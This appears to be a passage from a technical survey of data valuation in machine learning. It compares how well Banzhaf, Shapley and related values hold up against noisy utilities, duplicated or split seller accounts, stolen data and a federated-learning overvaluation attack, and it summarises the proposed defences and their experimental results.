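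If each estimate may be off by ε, the order of two values is guaranteed only when they are more than 2ε apart, because the estimates can err in opposite directions. In a large dataset, the gaps are tiny. Suppose accuracy rises by one percentage point as the training set grows from 450 to 550 examples, the range where nearly all the Banzhaf weight falls for 1,000 examples. An average example is then worth about 0.0001. To guarantee the order of two examples whose values are 0.0001 apart, ε has to be 0.00005, and the formula gives about 147 billion runs.

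The formula is conservative because it covers utilities anywhere between 0 and 1. Real accuracies on random halves of a dataset vary much less. If their standard deviation is one percentage point, about 160,000 runs reduce the typical error of an estimated value to 0.00005. That many runs is practical for a small classifier, but hardly for a model that takes a day to train.

With few contributors, sampling may not be worthwhile. Twelve companies have 4,096 possible subsets, so computing exact Banzhaf values takes 4,096 training runs, while the formula gives 2.3 million for sampling at ε = 0.01. At that precision, sampling requires fewer runs than training on every subset only when there are 22 or more contributors.

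More runs also don't remove errors in the utilities themselves. Wang and Jia's guarantee for noisy utilities has an extra error term that stays the same however many subsets the valuer draws. If every utility is off by η, this term is 2η, the same limit as before.

### Agreement between repeated valuations

Wang and Jia's best-known experiment used 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth of them deliberately mislabelled. For each method they allowed 50,000 subsets and trained a small convolutional network on each subset five times with different seeds, which gave five sets of scores. The average rank correlation between these sets was 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings were close to random. For any cut-off up to half the dataset, fewer than 10% of the photographs that these two methods ranked above the cut-off in one set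 were above it in all five.

The five sets of scores behind the figure of 0.856 shared the same subsets, so the figure leaves out the disagreement that would arise if a second valuer drew different ones. The comparison with Shapley also depends on the estimators as well as on the values, as Wang and Jia acknowledge. They estimated Shapley values by adding photographs one at a time in random order, so a budget of 50,000 subsets gives about 25 marginal contributions per photograph, while the Banzhaf estimator uses all 50,000 utilities for every photograph. Wang and Jia say they used the best known estimator for each value. This makes the comparison fair for a practitioner with a fixed budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety margin.

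A stable ranking is useful only if it is also informative. To test this, Wang and Jia mislabeled a tenth of the examples in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued tenth. The table below gives F1 scores, which here equal the share of wrong labels found because the flagged and mislabeled groups are the same size. Random flagging would score about 0.10.

| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
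|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.193 | 0.135 | 0.165 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.152 | 0.086 |
| Click | 0.206 | 0.116 | 0.096 |
| Fraud | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.157 |
| Creditcard | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.113 |
| Vehicle | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.123 |
| Apsfail | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.096 |
| Phoneme | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.115 |
| Wind | 0.360 | 0.570 | 0.073 |
| Pol | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.097 |
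| CPU | 0.350 | 0.460 | 0.107 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.422 | 0.512 | 0.153 |

Banzhaf beats Shapley on eight datasets, loses on four and ties on one. All four losses are on datasets of 200 examples, some by a wide margin. Banzhaf wins on all four of the biggest datasets, though it finds only about a fifth of the wrong labels there. The estimators probably explain part of this pattern. With a budget of 100,000 subsets, the Shapley estimator uses about 500 marginal contributions per example in a dataset of 200 but only about 50 in a dataset of 2,000.

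In another test, Wang and Jia trained models by sampling high-valued examples more often. Banzhaf values gave the best or tied-for-best accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets. Their median lead over Shapley values was 0.7 percentage points.

### Weighted Banzhaf values

The safety margin is defined without assumptions about which subsets have errors in their measured utility. A valuer who knows that some subsets give noisier results than others might do better by relying on the less noisy ones. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu let each example join a subset independently with probability p, which is 0.5 for the ordinary Banzhaf value. Setting p to 1 gives leave-one-out, and setting it to 0 gives the score of a model trained on the example alone, minus the score of an untrained model. The Shapley value is the average of these weighted Banzhaf values with p spread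 evenly from 0 to 1.

The Maximum Sample Reuse estimator works for any p between 0 and 1, with no change except the bias of the coin. To choose p, Li and Yu assume a simple form of noise. Each example supplies one random factor when it is in the subset and another when it is out, and the error in U(S) is the product of all n factors. Let σ_in² and σ_out² be the variances of the two factors and c their covariance. If c is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue of all is the weighted Banzhaf value with

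$$p^*=\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}^2-c}{\sigma_{\text{out}}^2+\sigma_{\text{in}}^2-2c}.$$

"Most robust" here means that the values have the smallest worst-case entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are as a group. If the variances are equal, p* is 0.5 and the ordinary Banzhaf value is the most robust. If the variance is 1.5 without an example and 0.5 with it, and there is no covariance, p* is 0.75, so the valuer should train on larger subsets, where the noise is lower. Li and Yu fitted this model to the real training noise on ten examples from each of two datasets and got a p* of 0.53 both times, close to the ordinary Banzhaf value's 0.5. They describe the noise model as idealised, and its guarantee holds only for noise that fits it.

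An adversary is under no obligation to produce noise that fits, and moving p away from 0.5 weakens the worst-case protection. Putting Li and Yu's weights into Wang and Jia's formula gives a safety margin of

$$\tau\,\bigl(p^2+(1-p)^2\bigr)^{-(n-2)/2}.$$

With 20 examples, the safety margin of the weighted Banzhaf value falls from 512τ at p = 0.5 to 69τ at p = 0.25 and 2.5τ at p = 0.05. The Shapley value's safety margin is 13τ.

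Li and Yu then compared rankings across ten random seeds on 20 datasets, with 400,000 utility evaluations per method. The average rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.97 for the ordinary Banzhaf value and never above 0.33 for Shapley, which extends support for Wang and Jia's finding to many more datasets. But the ordinary Banzhaf value was the most consistent choice on only one of the 20, and the best p ranged from 0 to 0.85. Using the best p sometimes raised the correlation a lot, such as from 0.73 to 0.96 on a dataset of gas sensor readings, but other gains were under 0.02. Li and Yu picked the best of 21 settings after seeing the results, so a valuer who must choose p in advance should expect smaller gains.

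On the 2DPlanes dataset, p = 0.80 gave the most consistent ranking, but p = 0.05 was best at finding wrong labels. It was best at this on 13 of the 20 datasets, despite its small safety margin. The ordinary Banzhaf value found more wrong labels than Shapley on 18 datasets, including Wind, where Wang and Jia had found Shapley far ahead. Li and Yu used more examples and much shorter training, so which value does better on a given dataset can depend on how the valuer trains the models. They conclude that no semivalue is best in every setting.

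### Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A valuer can avoid both sampling and training noise when the model is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and labels each new case by a vote among the k closest ones. This classifier has no training step, so there is no noise from random seeds. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithms for computing exact Banzhaf values for these classifiers, without sampling.

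The utility of a subset is 1 if it classifies a test example correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the final value is an average over test examples. A training example can change the outcome only if it is among the k closest in the subset and the vote is nearly tied. The algorithm sorts the training examples by distance and counts the subsets where both conditions hold without listing them, by tallying votes from the nearest example outwards and from the farthest inwards. When all votes count equally, the time for each test example grows as nk², where n is the size of the dataset, so it is linear in n for a fixed k.

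If closer neighbours get heavier votes, computing the values exactly is #P-hard, so a fast exact method for arbitrary weights almost certainly doesn't exist. Rounding the weights to a limited number of levels makes the computation manageable. Its running time then grows as Wkn², where W is the largest possible total of k weights. For a single test example, Zhang and colleagues valued a million training examples with equal votes and 10,000 with weighted votes, each within ten hours. Exact Shapley algorithms for the same utility could not value 10,000 in that time in either case.

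Their most relevant result for manipulation comes from a small demonstration. They injected randomly labeled points into one corner of a two-dimensional dataset, as a seller might pad its data with junk. With k = 5, the injected points had Banzhaf values of zero and the original points kept their values. With Shapley values, the injected points received credit, and the total value of the original points fell by more than 25%.

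Suppose 50 genuine points lie closer to the test example than a junk point does. The junk point gets a vote only if fewer than five of those 50 are in the subset. The Banzhaf value includes each point with probability one half, so the chance of this is about 2 in 10 billion, and the junk point's value rounds to zero. The Shapley value gives small subsets much more weight, so the chance is 5 in 51, or almost 10%.

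This protection exists because nearest-neighbour classifiers ignore distant points, so it depends on the junk staying far from the test examples. It does not come from the safety margin, since the injected points change the dataset. A seller who can guess roughly what the test examples look like could place points near them, an attack that Zhang and colleagues did not test.

Banzhaf values did poorly at detecting wrong labels in tests on 12 datasets. Influence functions and a version of the Shapley value that gives partial credit for each correct neighbour found far more of the wrong labels. On MNIST their F1 scores were 0.48 and 0.45, compared with 0.30 for Banzhaf. The Banzhaf value misses a mislabelled point whose neighbours outvote it, because such a point rarely changes a prediction. Zhang and colleagues argue that these points do little harm anyway. When they flipped the labels of the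 lowest-valued points, accuracy rose significantly for points selected by Banzhaf value but often stayed the same for the first few points selected by the partial-credit Shapley value.

The closest comparison is with exact Shapley values for the same all-or-nothing utility and weighted votes. Shapley values found more wrong labels than Banzhaf values on eight of the 12 datasets and equally many on the other four, though most of the differences were small. Banzhaf values usually did better in Wang and Jia's and Li and Yu's experiments, where both the utilities and the estimates were noisy.

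## Copies and false identities: valuing clusters instead of accounts

The safety margin protects a fixed list of contributors, but anyone who can open a second account can lengthen the list. In the earlier game with three holders, where A and B have copies of a record worth 0.6 and C's record adds 0.3, suppose A registers under several names and submits its record under each. The model is no better for it, but A's total payment changes:

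| Accounts A uses | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Banzhaf rescaled to sum to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.3375 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.277 |

The Shapley value divides the record's 0.6 equally among the accounts that hold it, so A collects two thirds with two accounts and three quarters with three. The extra money comes from B, whose payment falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.15, while C still gets 0.3.

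Under the Banzhaf value, an account holding the record earns only from subsets that contain no other holder. Each new account halves the proportion of such subsets, so A's m accounts earn 0.6 × m/2ᵐ in total. A second account leaves A's total at 0.3, and a third lowers it. But the second account also cuts B's value from 0.3 to 0.15, so all the values add up to 0.75 instead of 0.9. A payer with 0.9 to distribute has to raise every payment by a fifth, which increases A's total to 0.36.

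Paying the raw values leaves the payer with 0.15 that belongs to nobody and lets A halve a competitor's income for free. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, describe similar faults in an earlier rule that penalised similar data. That rule left some revenue unallocated, and a seller willing to lose money could still hurt a rival. Their solution is for markets where sellers supply columns of data, such as readings from a wind farm. When it scores a model without some columns, it fills them in without using the remaining columns to guess their values, so a copy can't earn money by standing in for the original. They prove that this removes the incentive to copy, but their market uses regressions that are linear in their coefficients.

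### Which semivalues reward copying

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) identifies which semivalues reward copying when the utility meets two conditions. The utility must be submodular, meaning that a contributor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. It must also be replication-redundant, meaning that a copy adds nothing to a set that already holds the original or another copy. The three-holder game meets both conditions.

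Under these conditions, an account earns only from subsets that contain none of its owner's other copies. Those are the subsets that the original could join anyway, so copying creates no new marginal contributions and only changes their weights. Let n be the number of contributors before the attack, and let z_c be the attacker's average marginal contribution to groups of c other contributors. With k extra copies, the attacker's total payment is

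$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c^{(k)}\,z_c,\qquad \alpha_c^{(k)}=(k+1)\binom{n-1}{c}\,w_c^{(n+k)},$$

where the last factor is the semivalue's weight for subsets of size c in a game with n + k accounts.

In an example from Han and colleagues, a contributor adds 3 to the utility of the empty set, 2 on average to that of one other contributor, and 1 to that of both others together. The Shapley value weights these contributions equally, giving 2. If the contributor adds one copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the combined value of the original and the copy rises to 7/3. The first copy brings the largest increase, but more copies move the weight further towards small subsets, where a submodular utility gives the largest contributions. The total approaches U({i}), the utility of a model trained on the attacker's data alone. In the three-holder game, this limit is 0.6, which leaves B with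 nothing.

Making k extra copies multiplies all the Banzhaf weights by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is 1 for one extra copy, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three, so the attacker's total value shrinks towards zero as k grows. Leave-one-out values drop to zero at the first copy. Han and colleagues prove that a semivalue resists any number of copies exactly when, for every cutoff size, copying never increases the combined weight on subsets up to that size. Altering the copies slightly helps the attacker little, because if an altered copy adds at most ε to the value of a set that already contains another, the alterations gain at most (k + 1)ε more than submitting exact copies.

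The theorem covers only raw values, and rescaling undermines it in every game that meets the two conditions. One extra copy leaves the attacker's raw Banzhaf total unchanged. Everyone else's value falls or stays the same, because a random subset now contains the attacker's data with probability three quarters instead of one half, and data contributes less to a set that already holds more. So the attacker's share of the total can rise but never fall. Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which cuts the weight of each small subset to that of a middle-sized one. It has the same weakness. In the three-holder game, a second account raises A's rescaled payment from 0.277 to 0.327.

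They tested these rules on a forest-cover dataset and two image collections, with one copying contributor and three to five honest ones. The copier's share of the payout grew under the Shapley value in every setting, and they report that the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values were robust to the copying. They plotted shares instead of raw values because they expected both to follow the same trend. But in the three-holder game, A's raw Banzhaf total stays the same when A goes from one account to two, while its share rises from 33% to 40%.

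### Splitting without copying

A contributor can also divide its data among several accounts without overlap. Burnat and Davidson, in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two contributors, A and B, where the model is worth 1 with both datasets and nothing with only one. Each contributor has a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose A moves half its data to a second account, and the model needs both halves as well as B's data, as could happen with two halves of a set of translation pairs. All three accounts are then equally necessary, so each gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3.

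The example proves the paper's impossibility theorem: no payment rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by replacing one account with several. This is true even if the utility is always 0 or 1 and never falls when data is added. One counterexample is enough because requiring exact Shapley values already fixes every payment. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that pay something other than the accounts' Shapley values, so such a rule may still prevent these gains.

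With n indispensable contributors, one that splits into k accounts multiplies its total Shapley payment by nk/(n + k − 1). With ten contributors, splitting into two accounts multiplies the payment by 1.82. Charging for each extra account limits splitting, because each new account adds less than the one before. In the two-contributor example, A's second account adds 0.167 and its third adds 0.083, so a fee of 0.1 per extra account would stop A at two. Raw Banzhaf values do not reward splitting into two accounts here, and they penalise splitting into more. But rescaling the values to sum to 1 gives each of the three accounts 1/3, so A gets 2/3, the same as under Shapley.

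Copying and splitting are profitable in opposite circumstances. Copying raises a contributor's Shapley total when contributors' data can replace each other, as A's and B's records can in the three-holder game, but lowers it when both contributors are indispensable. In that case, if A puts a full copy of its dataset in the second account, the model needs B and only one of A's two accounts, so A's total drops from 1/2 to 1/3. An attacker who knows roughly how its data relates to everyone else's can choose between copying and splitting accordingly.

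### The quotient mechanism

Burnat and Davidson propose to stop treating accounts as the players. Their quotient mechanism works in five steps:

1. Build an *evidence graph*. Each submitted unit, which may be an example, a document or a whole file, is a point in the graph. The payer links two units if there is evidence that they are really the same thing, such as matching file hashes, similar embeddings, a shared watermark or licence records.
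2. Treat each connected group of units as a *cluster*. Links chain together, so two units can share a cluster without resembling each other.
3. Choose a *representative* for each cluster, which is the data the model will actually train on. The payer might keep one of several identical examples, cap the number of examples, or keep them all but fix their combined weight in training.
4. Compute a semivalue with the clusters as players, training each model on the representatives of a subset of clusters.
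5. Divide each cluster's payment among the accounts in it.

The effect of clustering depends on the last step, when the payer divides each cluster's value among its members. In the three-holder game, A's and B's copies form one cluster worth 0.6, however many accounts A has. If the payer divides that 0.6 equally among the accounts, A gets 0.4 with two accounts and 0.45 with three, the same as under the ordinary Shapley value, so clustering has achieved nothing. To hold A at 0.3, the payer has to know that A's accounts belong to one owner and B's to another. The payer can't tell this from the submissions alone, because one person with two accounts looks the same as two people with the same record.

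Clustering works when a cluster holds only one contributor's data. This is usually true when other people's data is similar enough to the attacker's to compete with it, but not similar enough to fall into the same cluster.

### What the theorems guarantee

Under the exact theorem, an attacker's total payment stays the same, for any semivalue and any utility, if two conditions hold. The attack must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the attacker's accounts must together receive the same share of every cluster as its single honest account would have. The proof is short, since unchanged cluster values multiplied by unchanged shares give unchanged payments. The hard part is meeting the conditions. The theorem doesn't cover poisoned data or false reports about data or costs.

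For imperfect evidence, Burnat and Davidson prove a bound with four terms:

$$\text{increase in payment}\;\le\;\text{leakage}+\text{escape}+\text{drift}+2K\eta.$$

*Leakage* is the value the attacker gains from a larger share of its existing clusters. *Escape* is the value of altered copies that the evidence graph misses and counts as new clusters. *Drift* is the change in the values of the attacker's existing clusters. K is the number of clusters after the attack, and η is the largest error in any cluster's estimated value.

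The bound helps explain why a defence fails, but a payer can't use it as a certificate. The leakage and drift terms compare the attack with the attacker's honest submission, which the payer never sees. The last term also grows quickly. With 500 clusters and an error of 0.001 in each, it equals 1, the full utility of a perfect classifier. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that merge several of the attacker's own clusters into one. For rescaled Banzhaf payments, the bound needs further assumptions about how stable the totals are.

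These guarantees also cover only payments. If the company bases payments on the representatives but trains its final model on the raw submissions, ten copies of an example still count ten times in that model.

### Results on simulated attacks

Burnat and Davidson tested the mechanism with a logistic regression model on a synthetic task in which eight providers each held 60 examples. The figures below are manipulation gains averaged over 50 random seeds, where 1 means the attack changed nothing.

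| Attack | Shapley over accounts | Raw Banzhaf over accounts | Clusters by similarity (threshold 0.99) | Clusters by source label | Clusters by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three accounts, no overlap | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

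The mechanism turned a 74% gain from copying into a small loss, and grouping accounts by similarity alone worked as well as grouping them by their true owners. It had no effect when a provider split data across accounts without overlap, because no example in one account resembles an example in another closely enough to reveal the shared owner. Source labels don't help either unless they identify the provider. The payer needs evidence about the people behind the accounts, such as identity checks, payment details or licence records.

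A loose similarity threshold can make splitting more profitable than it is with no defence. Similarity is the cosine between two examples' feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. When Burnat and Davidson lowered the threshold from 0.99 to 0.85, the gain from splitting rose to 1.84, compared with 1.60 for undefended Shapley. The gain from near-copies also rose, to 1.25, but stayed below the undefended 1.74. At 0.85 the graph merges unrelated providers. If an honest account is clustered with the attacker's three accounts, equal division gives the attacker three quarters of the cluster's payment.

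The next experiment started with perfect knowledge of ownership and added errors. Deleting 40% of the true links raised the gain from near-copies only to 1.13, while adding false links between 40% of the unrelated pairs raised it to 2.46. With 20% false links, dividing each cluster's payment in proportion to the number of distinct examples each account supplied, instead of equally among accounts, reduced the gain from near-copies from 1.80 to 1.38 and the gain from splitting from 1.82 to 0.84. This rule requires a fixed way to decide who owns an example that several accounts submitted, and an attacker will try to exploit whatever method the payer chooses.

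### Thresholds for images and text

The right threshold depends on the data. Burnat and Davidson tested near-copies on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and two text collections, AG News and IMDB reviews, using features from existing neural networks. Four providers had 50 examples each. The gain was at most 1.01 at the thresholds they tested within the ranges below.

| Data | Gain with no defence | Thresholds predicted to work | Gain outside that range |
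|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.07 | 0.88 to 1.00 | – |
| AG News | 1.72 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 1.78 at 0.95 and above |
| IMDB | 1.90 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 2.02 at 0.50; 1.92 at 0.95 |
| STL-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.00 | 2.00 at 0.65 and below |

A strict threshold works for the images but misses the copied text. The attacker in these tests adds random noise of a fixed size to each feature vector. Image vectors have a length of about 28, so the noise barely changes their direction, and the cosine similarity between copy and original stays near 0.9998. Text vectors have a length of 1, and the same noise lowers the similarity to about 0.92. Chaining sets the lower limit of each range, because a few moderately similar pairs can link provider to provider until all four are in one cluster, even though most pairs of examples are far apart.

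Burnat and Davidson used CIFAR-10 and AG News to develop their method for predicting the range, and IMDB to tune it, so STL-10 is the only independent test. They predicted its range accurately before running any attacks. But copying earned the attacker nothing on STL-10 even without a defence, probably because each image provider held a different class and so had no close competitor to take money from. The test therefore shows that the method can predict which thresholds do harm, but gives little evidence about whether the chosen threshold stops a profitable attack.

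The predicted upper limits also assume that the attacker adds that amount of noise. Someone who rewrites a document thoroughly could push the similarity well below 0.92, but lowering the threshold to catch the rewrite would start to merge honest providers.

### Cost when few examples cluster

Estimating Shapley values from random orders takes one training run per player per order, so clustering greatly reduces the computation when it leaves few players. In the image and text tests, 200 examples from four honest providers formed four clusters, and valuing those takes about a fiftieth of the work of valuing each example. The main synthetic test used 256 random orders, or about 2,000 runs for eight clusters, each of which fitted a small logistic regression.

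In a real collection, most examples may be unique. If 10,000 single examples form 10,000 clusters, 256 orders take 2.56 million training runs, and the payer still has to build the graph. Burnat and Davidson say that their experiments don't show the method can scale to this case. With twice as many providers and twice as many examples per provider, one seed on AG News took 2 hours 19 minutes, and the matching CIFAR-10 run didn't finish in four hours. In the AG News run, undefended gains reached 3.30 for near-copies and 3.96 for a three-way split. Clustering by true owner brought both back to about 1, but a single seed is weak evidence.

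### Measuring variety instead of accuracy

Another approach changes the utility so that copies add almost nothing to it. Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, value a dataset by the variety of its inputs and train no model. If X is the table of inputs, with one row per example, its volume is the square root of the determinant of XᵀX, which is large when the rows point in many different directions. Volume alone is easy to inflate. Adding m copies of an example multiplies it by

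$$\sqrt{1+m\,h},$$

where h is the example's leverage. With a leverage of 0.1, thirty copies double the volume, and there is no upper limit.

Xu and colleagues therefore divide the input space into small cubes, replace the examples in each cube with their average, and compute the volume of these averages. They then multiply this volume by a factor for each occupied cube, 1 + α + α² + …, with one term after the initial 1 for every example in the cube. If α is below 1, each factor can't exceed 1/(1 − α), so unlimited copying multiplies the value by at most (1 − α)^−q, where q is the number of occupied cubes. Setting α to 1/(10n), where n is the number of examples before copying, caps the inflated value at about 110% of the honest value. The payer doesn't know n and has to estimate it from the number of occupied cubes.

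The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee for exact copies, but a copy altered enough to land in an empty cube counts as new data. Wider cubes make such evasion harder but erase more of the real variety in the data. The method needs no training runs, and it uses no evaluation set that someone could slant to favour a seller.

But variety is a weak guide to usefulness. Xu and colleagues compared pairs of random datasets of equal size in simulations with up to ten input features. They report only that the dataset with the larger volume gave the smaller prediction error more than half the time. Volume also ignores labels, so a seller could replace every label with a random one and be paid the same. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, notes that earlier work often attributed the method's poor results in practice to this.

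A copy-resistant utility does not stop false names by itself either. The utility in the three-holder game gives copies no credit, yet A still earns more under the Shapley value by opening a second account. A payer who uses volume in a Shapley calculation can have the same problem.

### Adding up the values of single examples

Splitting data across accounts without overlap defeats similarity evidence, but a valuation method can remove the gain from splitting. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, compute a Shapley value for every example and give each group the sum of its examples' values. Suppose a model scores 0.6 with one of three interchangeable records, 0.8 with two and 0.9 with all three. A owns two of the records and B owns one. If the accounts are the players, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.35. If A then splits its records between two accounts, each record gets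 0.3 and A gets 0.6 in total. The Faithful Group Shapley value gives A 0.6 in both cases, so A gains nothing by splitting.

Lee and colleagues call this manoeuvre a shell company attack. They prove that it is profitable on average when a model's returns to extra data diminish quickly at first and then more gradually, which is common in machine learning. They also prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley conditions and a fifth condition, that a group's value must not depend on how other people's data is divided into groups. The rule avoids Burnat and Davidson's impossibility theorem because it doesn't pay accounts their own Shapley values. In the example with two indispensable contributors, it pays A 2/3 whether or not A splits.

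In one test, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on four brands' logos, using 30 images per brand, and split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10. When each group counted as a player, the split raised those two brands' shares so much that they received more than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". Under the new rule, the shares stayed stable.

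The rule fixes splitting but makes copying easier. With accounts as players, A gains nothing in the three-holder game by submitting its record twice under one name, because the second copy doesn't change the account's contribution to any group. With single examples as players, the second copy raises A's value from 0.3 to 0.4, even without a false name. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first and acknowledge that copying remains an open problem. Burnat and Davidson describe how to combine the two methods for the Shapley value: cluster the copies, compute a value for each cluster, and add up the values of each owner's clusters. In theory, this handles both copies and splits as long as the clusters are small units of data and each belongs to one owner, but their benchmark doesn't include it.

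Valuing examples one at a time also takes more computation than valuing a group as a whole. Lee and colleagues' algorithm estimates a group's total value directly, mostly by comparing pairs of models whose training sets differ in a single example. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of n training examples, it needs on the order of n training runs, ignoring logarithms and the precision required. Estimating each example's value and adding them up needs on the order of n². With 10,000 examples, the direct algorithm still needs at least tens of thousands of runs, and the result depends on assumptions that limit how much one example can change the model.

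### Data copied from someone else

So far the attacker has owned the data it copied. Suppose instead that B stole a copy of A's record. A's record was worth 0.6 before the theft, and afterwards A and B get 0.3 each under either the Shapley or the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value's resistance to copying doesn't prevent this, because B starts with nothing and needs only one account. Clustering groups the two records and still gives B half of their value.

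Preventing this requires information about who had the data first. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on arrival when contributors join in a random order. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proposed relaxing the symmetry condition, which requires identical examples to receive equal values. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea to any record of which data came from which, as long as it contains no loops. It averages only over orders in which every original arrives before its derivatives. A then always joins before B and gets the full 0.6, while B gets nothing however many accounts it opens. The valuer can also use weights to make less trusted contributors tend to arrive later.

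The researchers tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with eight providers of 100 examples each. The providers included an original owner, a copier and a "poisoner" that copied data and randomly flipped labels. On MNIST, the ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit. Restricting the order of arrival returned credit to the sources and revealed that the copier's data had negative value. Adding weights lowered the values of the copier and poisoner further, but the researchers had chosen the weights to penalise them, so this further drop largely reflects that choice.

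Sampling valid orders takes extra computation but no extra training. Most of the computation still goes into training one model per player per order. Lee and colleagues got small errors from a few hundred orders in an artificial game with known answers. For 800 examples, 300 orders would take 240,000 utility evaluations, which is manageable for the nearest-neighbour classifier they used but not for a large network.

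The method depends on the record of origins. Lee and colleagues tested how much errors in such a record matter by adding and deleting single links in a related problem, the scoring of 12 census variables. Most changes moved the scores by less than 5%, but a few moved them much more, and a thief won't choose a link at random. In the three-holder game, reversing the one link between A and B transfers the whole 0.6 to B, and a platform that trusts upload dates would make this mistake whenever the thief uploads first. As Burnat and Davidson point out, the method does not check whether the reported origins or weights are true.

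Two contributors may also each claim to be the original, which creates a loop. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by making orders that contradict a claim less likely instead of forbidding them. The payments then depend on how heavily the valuer weighs each claim, and Lee and colleagues warn that priority-aware valuation is not an automatic procedure.

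## Payment rules that reward honest reporting

Clustering assumes that the payer holds the data and can train any model it needs. In federated learning, the contributors, called clients, keep their data, so the central server needs their help to value it. To measure how the model performs without some of a client's records, the server asks the client to retrain without them, but it can't verify that the client does so.

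In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, Shuyuan Zheng and colleagues show how a client can exploit the server's reliance on clients for retraining. If the server held the data, it could do the retraining itself and the attack would not work.

### The data overvaluation attack

Each client's data comes in blocks, such as one block per region. The server computes a value for every block and pays the client based on the sum of those values. It does this after training the final model, so a client that cheats during the valuation doesn't damage the model.

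Any value that is additive in the utility, including every semivalue, is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the models trained. A client's total value therefore rises with the utility of some models and falls with the utility of others. In the data overvaluation attack, the client secretly trains a model on all its data when that model's utility has a positive weight in its total, and corrupts its data when the weight is negative. It does not interfere with a training run if doing so would raise the other clients' total value, since they may be competing for the same money.

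Suppose client A has two blocks, a₁ and a₂, and client B has one block, b. Under the Shapley value, A's total works out as follows:

| Blocks used in training | Weight in A's total | Utility if A is honest | Utility if A attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ alone | +1/6 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| a₂ alone | +1/6 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| a₁ and a₂ | +1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| b alone | −1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a₁ and b | −1/6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
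| a₂ and b | −1/6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| all three (the final model) | +2/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A's total rises from 0.55 to 0.75, and B's falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

Leave-one-out is even easier to attack, because A only has to sabotage the runs that leave out one of its own blocks. Under the Banzhaf value, the weight depends only on how many of its own blocks A is asked to use: it is positive if A is asked to use more than half, negative if fewer than half, and zero if exactly half. A gains nothing in this example, but it would if it had three blocks.

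The safety margin gives little protection against this attack, even though the attack is an error in the measured utilities. In three quarters of all subsets, a client with three blocks is asked for only one or two of them, and it can greatly change the measured utility of each of those subsets.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three clients on seven tasks covering tables, images and text. They used three federated training methods, which differ in what the clients send to the server. The figures below are average symmetric percentage changes. This measure divides the change by the mean of the old and new values, so a rise of 77% corresponds to a manipulation gain of about 2.25.

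| Value | Attacker's value | Other clients' total | Attacker's value when the server hides the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% | +97% |
| Beta Shapley, which favours small subsets | +85% | −35% | +92% |
| Shapley | +77% | −90% | +52% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | −71% | +74% |

The last column shows results for a defence in which the server doesn't tell clients whose data is in each run. The server still has to tell the attacker which of the attacker's blocks to use, and the attacker can estimate the sign of the weight from that. Hiding the subset reduced the attacker's gain under Shapley but not under the other three values. Under Banzhaf, the attacker's value rose further, although the other clients' total also rose, by 23%.

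### Truth-Shapley

Zheng and colleagues' solution, Truth-Shapley, has two steps:

1. Treat each client's full dataset as one player and compute the ordinary Shapley value. This is the client's payment.
2. Work out what that payment would have been if the client had held only some of its blocks, for every subset of them. Then use the Shapley value again to divide the payment among the blocks.

In the example, A's full dataset has a utility of 0.70 alone and adds 0.40 to the utility of B's. A's payment is the average of these two values, 0.55, the same as before, but the calculation uses none of the runs that A tampered with.

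Step 2 uses models trained on part of A's data, and A can still cheat in those runs. Such cheating only moves value between A's own blocks, so it can't change A's total, but it could matter to a server that uses block values to decide which data to keep.

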